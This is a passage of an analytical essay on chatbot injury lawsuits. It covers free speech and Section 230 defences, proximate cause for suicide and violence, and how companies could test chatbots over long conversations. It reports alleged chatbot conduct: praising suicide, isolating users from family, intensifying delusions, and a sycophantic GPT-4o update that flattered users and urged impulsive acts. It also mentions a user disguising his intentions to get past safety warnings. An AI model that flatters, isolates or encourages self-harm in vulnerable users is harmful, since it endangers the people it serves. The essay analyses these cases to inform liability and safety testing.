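After K.G.M. won her verdict, Meta argued that she had been addicted to other people's content, not the platform, as Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected this argument on June 9, 2026. She had repeatedly told jurors not to base liability on activities that the immunity law protects. On free speech, she read *Moody* as protecting a company's decisions about which posts to carry, but not as addressing harm caused by a platform's design features rather than its content. Meta responded that it expects an appeals court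 to overturn the ruling, according to Boies Schiller Flexner.

A federal judge in Illinois had reached the opposite result in *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), a case about children allegedly addicted to games such as Roblox. The judge thought "addictive" was another word for engaging. The plaintiffs argued that the companies could have fixed the features without changing any content. The judge compared this to arguing that a law against ending chapters on cliffhangers would not affect free speech because it only moved the chapter headings.

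For chatbots, the outcome may depend on which feature the family blames. Courts more readily accept rules that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its message, which favours complaints about session limits or stored memory. A claim that the chatbot praised suicide concerns its message, so the family would need to fit it into an exception such as incitement. The alleged facts of Zane Shamblin's last four hours come closer to meeting incitement's imminence requirement than a song could, but his parents would still have trouble proving intent, because no person at OpenAI meant him to die.

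A family that bases its claim on months of isolation has a stronger response to a First Amendment defense than one that relies on the final exchange. But it must then prove that the chatbot's design features, and not just particular replies, caused the harm.

Goldman goes further and argues that missing age checks can never be a defect, because the government may not require websites to check ages. That was already an overstatement, and it became harder to defend a month later, when the Supreme Court, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. The decision helps families most when the complaint concerns sexual role play with a child.

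### Section 230 and text that the company's own model writes

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, an online service shall not be "treated as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another", so people usually cannot sue Facebook over a stranger's post. Reason gives the example of defamation on Facebook, for which the person who posted it is responsible and Meta is not. In *Dyroff*, the case about the man who bought drugs from someone he met on a website, the appeals court found no duty and also applied Section 230 because other users had written the posts.

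The Section 230 defence depends on whether the information came from "another" provider. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider, and when ChatGPT writes a new sentence to a user, no other person supplied it. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) said that Section 230's protections "almost certainly do not extend to AI-generated content", but acknowledged that no court had definitively settled the issue. Boies Schiller Flexner reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same during a 2023 hearing, and that Sam Altman appeared to distance AI companies from the law when questioned by a senator that year. This may be why Section 230 has not been central to the chatbot injury cases.

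Some lawyers still argue for immunity, and one theory is that a chatbot only remixes what other people wrote in its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this theory should fail when a plaintiff can prove that the false statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it. That argument is even stronger for a long emotional conversation, since no website in the training data contained a message to Adam Raine.

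Baran, Kim and Halberstadter argue instead that generative AI is a neutral tool. The software they discuss helps advertisers on social media, and they say it works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose. Applied to a chatbot, the argument would be that the user's prompts shaped the conversation and the company merely processed them. But the user does not write the chatbot's replies, which may run to three affectionate paragraphs in response to one despairing line.

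Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* cites *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a federal judge in California held that a platform does not lose its immunity by using generative AI to moderate content. The AI in that case, however, was helping to moderate what other people had written.

The argument for immunity is stronger for Character.AI, where users can create and share characters. If another user wrote the description of a character that later harmed a child, the company could argue that immunity covers the description. Garcia alleged that even these characters rely mainly on the company's own programming and training data. If so, immunity would not cover their replies.

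### Rulings on generated text in 2026

The closest decision on Section 230 is *Bouck v. Meta*, from March 2026. The plaintiffs blamed Meta for deceptive advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and alleged that its AI had generated the text and images. The federal court held that this degree of participation "is not protected by section 230". *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) quotes this passage and adds that the plaintiffs lost anyway. The court assumed the allegations were true, and Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that the decision binds no other court. Still, Meta's AI was only improving material that an advertiser had supplied. If that is enough to lose immunity, a company whose model writes every word of its side of a conversation has a weaker claim to immunity.

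In July, Delaware judge Meghan Adams let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over false accusations of sexual assault that its Bard chatbot had allegedly produced. She recognised "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided the motion on ordinary defamation precedents (Claims Journal, 2026). Courts have long allowed defamation suits despite the First Amendment, so the ruling does not show that a negligence claim over a suicide would survive a First Amendment defence. It does undercut any argument that a company cannot be liable for a statement merely because its software wrote it.

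The next ruling on free speech could come in the Florida State University case, where Law360 reports that the widow argues the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI. Her case is about a chatbot's alleged help with an attack, so even a clear win for her might not settle how the First Amendment applies to a chatbot that was only affectionate.

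## Can a company be the legal cause of a user's suicide or violence?

A family whose claim survives the free speech and immunity defences must still prove that the company's wrongdoing was both a cause in fact and a proximate cause of the death. A family that proves cause in fact can still lose on proximate cause.

Suppose a more careful reply on day 58 would have led Leo, the invented student, to phone his sister, and that he would have survived. The company's carelessness would then be a cause in fact of his death. A judge might still rule that it was not a proximate cause, because Leo made the last decision himself.

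### The traditional rule on suicide

A superseding cause is a later act or event that relieves the original wrongdoer of liability. American courts traditionally treated suicide as one, so a careless defendant was not liable for it even if the carelessness had driven the person to despair.

The leading California decision on the rule is *Tate v. Canonica*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1960. Justin Tate's widow and children alleged that the defendants had humiliated him with threats and accusations in front of relatives, friends and business associates, and that he killed himself as a result. Judge Duniway traced the older decisions to English law, which had treated suicide as a felony and let the Crown take the dead person's goods. California had never made suicide a crime, so he felt free to reconsider the rule.

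Duniway kept part of the rule that suicide is a superseding cause. If a defendant's negligence leaves someone able to understand the act and to stop himself, the suicide is a superseding cause and the defendant is not liable. If the negligence causes a mental illness that produces an uncontrollable impulse, the defendant can be liable. Some courts had required delirium or frenzy, but Duniway thought a person might know exactly what he was doing and still be unable to stop himself. In *Grant v. F. P. Lathrop Constr. Co* (1978), the California Court of Appeal treated such an impulse as a form of insanity, which it defined broadly enough to include a mind too disordered to exercise the will.

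This exception may suit a user such as Jonathan Gavalas, whose father alleges that Gemini drew him into a delusion. It is harder to apply to someone who calmly discussed his plans for weeks. In a workers' compensation case from about the same time as Tate's, the California Court of Appeal considered two medical opinions on a man's suicide. One doctor blamed a mental illness brought on by his stressful work in Mexico. A psychiatrist called the act volitional, because depressed patients may plan their suicides.

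Weeks of messages about suicide are a family's best evidence that the death was foreseeable, but the company can also use them to argue that the user had considered the act and chosen it.

Duniway recognised two other exceptions. Under one, a hospital that carelessly leaves a suicidal patient unguarded cannot blame the patient's own act, because it had a duty to prevent that act. To use this exception against a chatbot company, a family would first have to establish that the company had such a duty, which would be difficult.

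The other exception is for intentional wrongdoing. Someone who means to cause serious mental distress is liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, even if no one could have foreseen the suicide. But Duniway excluded deliberate acts by people who meant no injury. To use this exception, Adam Raine's parents would have to prove that someone at OpenAI intended to cause distress, not just that the company deliberately relaxed its self-harm safeguards.

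Intent is also a problem for the families who rely on California's criminal law. Four of the coordinated lawsuits cite the crime of deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and the Shamblin family's lawsuit also cites manslaughter, according to The Volokh Conspiracy.

Duniway left open whether a defendant could be liable for a fully voluntary suicide that was a foreseeable result of the wrongdoing. He noted that a third person's foreseeable act does not usually relieve the original wrongdoer of liability, and that the same might be true of the victim's own act. A family that cannot prove an uncontrollable impulse will want a California court to settle this question, and can cite a 2026 Washington State decision to argue for liability.

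### The families' case against Amazon

Four people aged 17 to 27 died in 2020 and 2021 after buying a toxic chemical from Amazon. Their families allege that Amazon had known since 2018 that people were using the chemical for suicide. They also allege that Amazon's software recommended related products to people who viewed the chemical, and that the company deleted reviews by grieving relatives.

Courts at first disagreed about such claims. The law firm Dechert (2024) explains that, in a similar case, a federal court held that a missing warning could not have caused the deaths because the buyers wanted the chemical for its known dangers. A Washington trial court refused to dismiss the four families' claims, but the state's Court of Appeals ruled for Amazon, relying on a 1930 decision about a man who killed himself after a taxi injured him.

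The Washington Supreme Court reversed that ruling in February 2026 in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc*. The majority found the taxi case different because suicide was not one of the risks that made the driving careless. Amazon allegedly knew about the risk of suicide before it sold the chemical, much as a hospital may know that a patient is suicidal. The court held that suicide was not automatically a superseding cause, and that a jury should decide whether it was a foreseeable result of the sales.

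Justice Mungia agreed with the result but would have abolished the old rule altogether. In his view, a person in unbearable pain acts under duress, so the decision to die is not voluntary in the legal sense. He also argued that the rule dated from a time when any fault by the injured person defeated a claim. Washington's legislature abandoned that approach in 1973, and juries now reduce the damages instead. Another justice agreed about the old rule but did not want to replace it with one under which suicide is never a superseding cause.

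The decision helps families who can show that a chatbot company already knew about the danger. The federal court's reasoning about warnings also does not apply well to chatbots, since Leo started using his chatbot for help with statistics, not because it was dangerous.

But the families in Washington alleged that the chemical had no legitimate household use, while most uses of ChatGPT are legitimate. The court decided only that the case could continue, so Amazon may still argue that the buyers misused the product. A California judge does not have to follow the decision, and many states still apply the traditional rule.

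### What Carter's conviction adds

In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld a conviction for involuntary manslaughter based almost entirely on words. Michelle Carter was 17 and her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, was 18. They rarely met and mostly communicated by text and phone. She first urged him to get professional help, but in his last weeks she pressed him to kill himself and scolded him for delaying. On the final night, he broke off an attempt, as he had before, and she told him by phone to resume it.

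The trial judge found that Carter's messages from June 30 to July 12 were reckless but did not cause Roy's death, so the case does not establish that weeks of messages can cause a suicide. The judge regarded Roy as the cause of his own actions until he stopped the attempt. He held Carter responsible because she then told Roy to resume. The earlier messages mattered because they showed how well she knew his fears.

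Families suing chatbot companies can still use part of this reasoning. The court accepted that words alone, from someone miles away, can overcome a vulnerable person's will to live, and it stressed that Carter was Roy's closest confidant. The trial judge also thought it irrelevant that Roy might have died in a later attempt. A company could likewise be liable for a death that might have happened months later anyway, although a jury could consider that when calculating damages.

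Prosecutors in Carter's case had to prove causation beyond a reasonable doubt, while a family suing in tort only has to show that it is more likely than not. Evidence too weak for a conviction could therefore still persuade a civil jury that weeks of messages contributed to a death. But the court upheld Carter's conviction because she had knowingly overpowered Roy's will. No OpenAI employee took part in Zane Shamblin's conversations, and months of affectionate replies may isolate someone without overpowering his will. If a court follows the approach of Carter's trial judge, Shamblin's parents will find it easier to prove that the final four hours of conversation caused his death than that the earlier months did.

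### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI told the court that Adam's death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT" (Carrier Management, 2025). It also blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (quoted in PC Gamer). The table matches OpenAI's main points to the legal arguments they support.

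| OpenAI's point | Legal argument | Effect in California if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Adam had suicidal thoughts for several years before using ChatGPT | No causation | Defeats the claims over his death |
| ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times | Reasonable care | Defeats negligence but not strict liability |
| He broke the terms of use | Misuse | Defeats the claims only if the misuse was unforeseeable and the real cause of his death |
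| He disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards | Comparative fault | Reduces the damages by his share of the fault |

A defendant has to take an injured person as it finds him, so Adam's history of suicidal thoughts does not settle causation. If ChatGPT led him to attempt suicide after he had lived with those thoughts for years, OpenAI could be liable even though a less vulnerable user would not have been harmed. His parents can point out that he had survived those thoughts before he used ChatGPT, which is some evidence of causation but not proof, since suicidal thinking can also worsen for other reasons.

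The 100 referrals are good evidence that OpenAI took some care, but they would count for much less if ChatGPT also gave Adam practical help, as his parents allege. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT to refuse certain requests automatically, including ones that would infringe copyright, and could shut down dangerous chats. If that is true, the jury may wonder why OpenAI guarded against copyright infringement more firmly than against a teenager's suicide.

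Misuse looks like OpenAI's weakest defence. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and banned using ChatGPT for self-harm or trying to bypass its safety measures, according to Gizmodo. A company that bans the use of its product for self-harm has foreseen that someone might use it that way. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, said in a statement that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal.

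OpenAI's better argument, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, is that Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. A jury could find him partly at fault, though it would compare him with a reasonable 16-year-old, not an adult. It would also have to consider who came up with the disguise. If ChatGPT suggested that he call his questions fiction, OpenAI could hardly blame him for doing so.

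How the family proves proximate cause may affect how much money it receives. Duniway thought it would be "anomalous" to blame someone for a suicide that the defendant's negligence had made involuntary. A family that proves an uncontrollable impulse can therefore argue that its damages should not be reduced for the suicide itself. If it instead accepts that the suicide was voluntary and relies on the question he left open, the jury will probably assign some of the fault to the person who died.

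The amount a family recovers also depends on the state. If a jury assigns 60 percent of the fault to the user, a California family still receives 40 percent of its damages. A Florida family would generally receive nothing, because a 2023 state law bars most claims when the injured person was more than half at fault.

### The substantial-factor test

California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. Under the state's standard jury instruction, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it does not have to be the only cause. A jury could therefore find that depression, trouble at school and a chatbot all contributed to one death.

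Conduct is ordinarily not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. If the jurors believe that Leo would have died on the same night whatever the chatbot wrote, they should find that the company did not cause his death, even if the chatbot's replies were very bad.

Families may cite *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), about a man who was exposed to asbestos from many sources at work and died of lung cancer. Because doctors cannot tell which fibres started a tumour, the Supreme Court of California allowed plaintiffs to prove that a company's asbestos was a substantial factor in adding to the total dose, and so to the risk of cancer. A family could argue that nobody can tell which of three hundred chatbot replies did the harm either. As in Kesner's case, though, the science on asbestos is much firmer than the science on chatbots.

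### From group studies to one person

Lawyers usually divide expert evidence on causation into general causation, which is whether a product can cause a certain kind of harm, and specific causation, which is whether it harmed a particular person. Group studies mainly address general causation, but experts sometimes use them to estimate how likely it is that the product harmed a particular person.

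Suppose that heavy chatbot users die by suicide at $R$ times the rate of otherwise similar people, and that chatbot use explains the whole difference. The share of the heavy users' deaths due to chatbot use is then

$$\frac{R - 1}{R}$$

Suppose chatbot use raises the suicide rate from 10 to 15 deaths per 100,000 people. Then $R$ is 1.5, and chatbot use explains a third of the deaths. Without other evidence, any particular death would more likely have had another cause. Chatbot use would explain more than half of the deaths only if $R$ were greater than 2, which some courts have used as a rough threshold. These two rates are invented because existing studies give no reliable value of $R$ for suicide.

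An average also conceals differences between people. An expert could argue that the risk was much higher for someone who talked to a chatbot until 3 a.m. every night and had stopped seeing friends. The expert would study medical records, interview relatives and try to rule out other explanations, such as bullying or a change of medication. Depression is especially hard to rule out because it may have existed before the person used the chatbot, and the chatbot may have made it worse.

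The judge decides whether jurors hear this evidence. In federal court, the party offering an expert has to show that the opinion is probably based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Florida has used a similar standard since 2019. In California, *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) requires judges to exclude speculative opinions, including those whose conclusions go too far beyond the data. An expert could probably testify that sycophantic chatbots make people less willing to apologise, because experiments support this. A judge should be much more sceptical of an expert who concluded from those experiments that sycophancy had caused a suicide.

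Carter's defence wanted a forensic psychologist to testify about the adolescent brain, but he had never examined Carter, and the judge excluded him. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the exclusion, although it acknowledged that it had approved similar testimony in another case. A psychiatrist can examine a surviving plaintiff such as Allan Brooks, but in a death case must rely on records and other people's memories. If the judge excludes a family's only expert on causation, the company may well win without a trial.

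### What a transcript can and cannot prove

The conversation is often the most detailed evidence in a chatbot case. OpenAI submitted Adam's complete transcripts to the court under seal, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*. In Carter's case, the judge had the couple's text history, which was apparently complete, but no recording of the calls on the final night, so he had to rely largely on a message Carter sent to a friend two months later. A chatbot's log would normally preserve the equivalent of those calls word for word.

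A full transcript shows who raised suicide first, what the chatbot replied and what the user wrote next. Suppose Leo writes on day 58 that he is about to phone his sister. The chatbot replies that she would not understand, and he answers that he won't call her. That exchange would be strong evidence that the chatbot influenced him, and it resembles the moment when Roy stopped and Carter told him to continue.

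The whole transcript matters because selected passages can mislead. In a conversation of several thousand messages, a family can find the ten worst replies and the company can find a hundred referrals to a crisis line. The order of these messages matters as much as their number, because a referral followed by weeks of encouragement is much less reassuring than one that ends the discussion of suicide or violence.

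Even a complete transcript records only what the user typed. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. The transcript can prove that he wrote this, but not whether he did it or how anyone responded.

A transcript also can't show what would have happened after a better reply. An expert could give Leo's conversation to a safer model and record its answer, much as *DelusionEval* did. The jury would then know what Leo might have read on day 58, but not whether he would have phoned his sister. Jurors would have to infer that from the rest of his life, such as whether he had called her on earlier bad nights. If they think both outcomes are equally likely, his parents have not proved causation.

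### Violence against other people

When a user attacks someone else, the victim's family does not have to overcome the rule about suicide. Usually, another person's act, even a crime, does not relieve the original wrongdoer of liability if it was reasonably foreseeable. The estate of Suzanne Adams should not have to prove that her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had lost control of himself. It alleges that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, Fortune (2025) reports. Transcripts showing that he trusted his mother until the chatbot suggested she was a threat would be strong evidence of cause in fact. If he already feared her, OpenAI could argue that his illness would have led to the same result. A jury may also assign much of the fault to Soelberg. In California, a company liable for negligence pays only its own percentage of the damages for losses such as companionship,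 so even if Adams's family proves causation, it may collect only a small part of those damages from OpenAI.

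## What would an adequate test of long conversations look like?

Adam Raine's parents argue that OpenAI hid a danger in GPT-4o from itself and the public by testing the model on isolated questions. Such single-turn tests score one reply to one prompt, while multi-turn tests score the model's behaviour across a whole conversation.

The parents' *First Amended Complaint* relies on two figures from the GPT-5 system card, in which OpenAI described its safety testing of that model. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100 percent when OpenAI tested its handling of self-harm instructions with single prompts, but 73.5 percent when the tests had several rounds of conversation. The complaint calls the 100 percent score an "illusion of perfect safety scores".

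GPT-4o scored 73.5 percent, so it failed about one test in four. But the two tests may have differed in more than length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the company's newer test conversations as deliberately difficult and built around cases that its models were not yet handling well. If the 73.5 percent comes from the same kind of test, harder cases explain part of the drop. To measure the effect of length alone, OpenAI would have to give the model the same request twice, once by itself and once at the end of a long conversation.

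The complaint also accuses OpenAI of concealing the weakness. That accusation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's publication of the figures on August 7, 2025, nineteen days before the Raines sued. Adam had died almost four months before they were published, so the figures are better evidence of what a multi-turn test could have found than of what OpenAI knew while he was alive. The complaint leaves open whether OpenAI discovered the problem before it launched GPT-4o or in the months after.

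### The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a faulty update to GPT-4o passed the company's tests. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, two weeks after Adam Raine died, so it played no part in his death.

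OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as maths and coding. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff did what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", chatting with the model to get a feel for its behaviour. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of ordinary users to compare their ratings and usage with other users'.

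The automated results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but OpenAI had not asked the testers to look for it, and none of its pre-launch tests measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Within two days of the release, user feedback had made the problem obvious, and on April 28 OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

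An A/B test was a poor way to find this fault, because users tend to rate agreeable replies highly. Such a test also includes few people in crisis. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15 percent of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. At that rate, a test with 10,000 users would include about 15 of them, and the average rating would hardly change even if the chatbot responded badly to all 15.

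OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics were good. It also acknowledged that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on the chatbot, but OpenAI had not yet made that work part of its pre-release checks.

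### Choosing the users

A better test would start with the people the chatbot might harm. To learn how its chatbot would treat Leo, the invented student, a company could ask clinicians who have treated suicidal young adults to write a profile of him. The profile would cover what he first wants from the chatbot, how he becomes isolated, what he conceals and how he reacts to advice. The test would also need profiles of other users, such as a 14-year-old in love with a fictional character, a man who is developing a delusion and a widow who cannot sleep.

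Some profiles should describe people who are sad or eccentric but in no danger. Otherwise a chatbot could pass by sending everyone to a crisis line. The distressed but non-delusional users in Aquilina and colleagues' simulations served a similar purpose.

Companies can find clinicians to help. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts worked on an update that October, and that replies that didn't meet the company's standards fell by 65 to 80 percent.

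The company should also keep some profiles away from the people who train the model. A developer that trains on the same cases it uses for testing may teach the model to handle those cases and little else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar precaution in jailbreak testing, where an AI model that had played no part in producing the training data wrote half of the test prompts.

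### Running the conversations

A company can test a chatbot on long conversations by replaying them or simulating them. In a replay, it gives the model a fixed conversation and scores the next reply. Every model receives the same text, so comparisons between models are fair, but each model has to continue from replies it did not write. In a simulation, a second AI model plays the user and responds to whatever the chatbot writes, so one bad reply can lead to another.

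OpenAI has used both methods. Its tests of GPT-5.1 typically replayed very long conversations in which earlier models had already behaved badly. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it added simulated users for conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, according to the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026). Replays are a good test of whether a new model can repair a conversation in which an older one behaved badly, but simulations are better for finding out whether the new model would behave badly itself.

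The conversations have to be long enough to resemble heavy use. Leo's sixty days might consist of a hundred separate chats and several thousand turns. Software could simulate them in much less than sixty days, as long as it gave the model the right dates, including the gaps between chats. OpenAI calls its simulated conversations "extended," but its GPT-5.3 Instant card does not list how many turns they had.

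A realistic test also has to include memory, because a series of short chats can add up to one long relationship. The company should run Leo's chats with memory on and again with it off, to see what effect memory has. Both runs should use the same standing instructions as the app. In May 2026, OpenAI said it had tested GPT-5.5 Instant without the product's additional safeguards, to make sure the model was safe by itself. This is sensible because safeguards can fail, but a company also needs to test the complete product people use.

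OpenAI tested one such safeguard for GPT-6 Astra, called "safety context", in difficult conversations about self-harm and violence. The system collects warning signs from several conversations and gives them to the model.

### Scoring whole conversations

OpenAI's tests with simulated users measure the share of the chatbot's replies that comply with its safety policies. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.1 percent on self-harm. If the test consisted of 100 conversations with 20 replies each, 178 of the 2,000 replies would violate the policies. Those replies could all fall within nine conversations or be spread across all 100. A company would need to know which had happened before it could fix the problem, so it should also report how many conversations contained a serious failure.

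Even a perfect score of this kind would not rule out the slow harm that many families allege, since a chatbot can isolate someone without writing any reply that breaks a rule. Clinicians could read Leo's simulated conversations up to day 21, day 41 and day 58, and ask the same questions each time. Has the chatbot encouraged him to see his friends, or has it presented itself as a replacement for them? Did it respond to signs that he had stopped going to classes? If it suggested that he get help, did it return to the subject or drop it at the next turn?

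Clinicians can't read thousands of long conversations, so an AI model has to do most of the grading. Clinicians should grade a random sample themselves without seeing the model's grades, and the sample should include conversations the model graded as safe. Otherwise they would find its false alarms but none of the failures it missed. An AI grader that is right 78 percent of the time, as Moore and colleagues' was, may be accurate enough to describe a broad pattern, but not to certify that a rare and dangerous reply never occurs.

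### Setting a pass mark and testing again

The company should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. In April 2025, OpenAI had no clear rule for what to do when expert testers were uneasy but the numbers were good, and it acted on the numbers. A pass mark for Leo's profile might require that the chatbot never encourages suicide, responds to a stated plan by directing him to a person who can help, and rarely interrupts users who are in no danger. A single average would not be enough, because excellent replies to the widow could hide terrible replies to Leo.

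The release of GPT-5.3 Instant shows why outsiders would want to know the pass mark. The model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on both of OpenAI's self-harm tests, but OpenAI still released it. The company said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm during live testing and would keep monitoring them. That decision may have been reasonable, but the system card gives no minimum score, so readers cannot tell how much worse the model would have had to do before OpenAI delayed it.

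Each update needs a new test because newer models are not reliably safer. On one of OpenAI's standard self-harm tests, scores rose from 83.6 percent for GPT-5.1 Instant to 93.6 percent for GPT-5.2 Instant, then fell to 88.4 percent for GPT-5.3 Instant and 87.8 percent for GPT-5.5 Instant. A small change to a model can matter as much as a new version, and OpenAI's lesson from April 2025 was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

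The company should test the old model again alongside the new one. OpenAI published those four scores in May 2026, but in March it had reported 87.4 percent for GPT-5.1 Instant on what appears to be the same test. Either the test or the model had changed in between, and OpenAI warns that such scores vary. Since one model's score could move by almost four points in two months, the 0.6-point gap between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 is too small to mean much.

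### How many conversations are enough?

Suppose that a chatbot has a 0.1 percent chance of giving a dangerous reply at each turn, and that what happens at one turn has no effect on the others. The chance of at least one dangerous reply in a conversation of $n$ turns is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

This comes to about 1.5 percent for 15 turns, 39 percent for 500, and 95 percent for a user who reaches 3,000 turns over several months.

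A single-turn test would probably miss the problem. If the company tested this chatbot with 300 separate prompts, the chatbot would get a perfect score about 74 percent of the time ($0.999^{300} \approx 0.74$). The company could then truthfully advertise a perfect score for a chatbot that gives a dangerous reply in more than a third of 500-turn conversations. Many published safety tests use no more than a few hundred prompts.

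Multi-turn tests can mislead in the same way if there are too few of them. Suppose the company runs 300 long conversations and finds no failures. If 1 percent of such conversations actually went wrong, it would still get this clean result about 5 percent of the time, since $0.99^{300}$ is roughly 0.05. By the usual standard of 95 percent confidence, the company can therefore claim only that the true rate is below about 1 percent. For tests without a single failure, a handy approximation for this upper limit is

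$$\frac{3}{\text{number of test conversations}}$$

A failure rate of one percent would mean 10,000 failures in a million long conversations. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure. At 500 turns each, that is 15 million replies. This would be a huge project for a university, but ChatGPT, with its hundreds of millions of weekly users, must already write more replies than that every day.

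Grading errors make the result less certain. If the AI grader misses a fifth of the failures, finding none in 300 conversations is consistent with a true rate as high as about 1.25 percent, rather than 1 percent. This limit applies only to conversations like the ones in the test. If all 300 came from ten invented user profiles, the company would have learned a lot about those profiles but much less about users who don't resemble them.

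### Why turns are not independent

The 39 percent figure unrealistically assumes that each reply is independent of the others. A model's earlier replies influence its later ones, so dangerous replies will tend to cluster.

In 1,000 conversations of 500 turns each, an average rate of 0.1 percent would produce about 500 dangerous replies. If turns were independent, about 394 conversations (39 percent) would contain at least one, and most of those would contain exactly one. If the dangerous replies came in runs of 25, only 20 conversations (2 percent) would contain any, but those 20 users would be in much greater danger.

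The calculation can also make a chatbot look too safe, because the risk per turn may grow as the conversation continues. Suppose the chance of a dangerous reply is 0.1 percent per turn for the first 100 turns and 0.5 percent per turn for the next 400. The chance of at least one dangerous reply is then about 88 percent. A company that extrapolated from the rate in short conversations would estimate 39 percent.

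Since the errors can go in either direction, no formula can convert a single-turn score into a safety rate for long conversations. The company has to run the long conversations and count how many go wrong.

### What OpenAI's system cards report

OpenAI had no benchmark for emotional reliance or for signs of psychosis and mania when it released the version of GPT-5 dated August 15, 2025. It later built both tests and ran them on that version. OpenAI reported in October that the August version had scored 27.3 percent on mental health and 50.7 percent on emotional reliance. The October 3 update scored 92.6 and 97.6 percent.

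These tests use hard cases, so the August score does not mean that ChatGPT mishandled almost three-quarters of all conversations about mental health. But the large improvement within two months suggests that the problem was not especially difficult to fix once OpenAI started measuring it, though some of the gain may reflect training on cases similar to the test.

In November, OpenAI reported that its next release, GPT-5.1 Instant, scored lower than the October model, with 88.3 percent on mental health, down from 94.4 percent, and 94.5 percent on emotional reliance, down from 98.6 percent. GPT-5.1 Thinking, the version that reasons before it replies, scored lower still on mental health, at 68.4 percent, although its predecessor had scored 46.6 percent. OpenAI also measured how often the new models gave bad replies to real users, but cautioned that these early measurements had wide error bars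 because such replies were extremely rare and the A/B tests were small.

The following scores from the system card for GPT-5.3 Instant are the shares of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies in conversations with simulated users.

| Subject of the conversation | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 83.2% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Emotional reliance | 94.5% | 95.2% | 99.2% |
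| Self-harm | 84.5% | 92.0% | 91.1% |

The scores for emotional reliance are encouraging because that test is closest to the families' claims about isolation. Scores for self-harm are still the lowest. OpenAI repeated these tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The tests of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 come closer to Leo's situation on day 41. They include conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intention is typically clear only from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI reports significant gains on all of them. It separately tests how the model treats users under 18, including whether it encourages emotional reliance. OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic role play with these users or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. The tests for users under 18 would have been relevant to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, but not to an adult such as Zane Shamblin.

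### Simulated users and real people

An AI model playing Leo may write more clearly than a student who has been awake all night, and may reveal his despair sooner. OpenAI describes its simulated users as "realistic, yet adversarial", meaning they try to draw out bad replies. Such users help find faults, but most lonely people are not trying to make a chatbot fail. A company could check how realistic its simulations are by mixing simulated conversations with real ones and asking clinicians to tell them apart.

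A simulated user also can't be harmed, so the test can show that a chatbot told Leo his friends didn't understand him, but not whether a real student would then have stopped seeing them. Measuring that requires human participants, and it would be unethical to randomly assign suicidal people to a chatbot that might make them worse. But researchers can study milder effects, such as loneliness, in volunteers, as the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI did in their 28-day trial.

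Replaying real conversations exposes nobody to new harm, but the company would need some of users' most private messages. Living users can agree to share them. When a user has died, relatives may be able to give permission, though the user might never have wanted them to read the messages.

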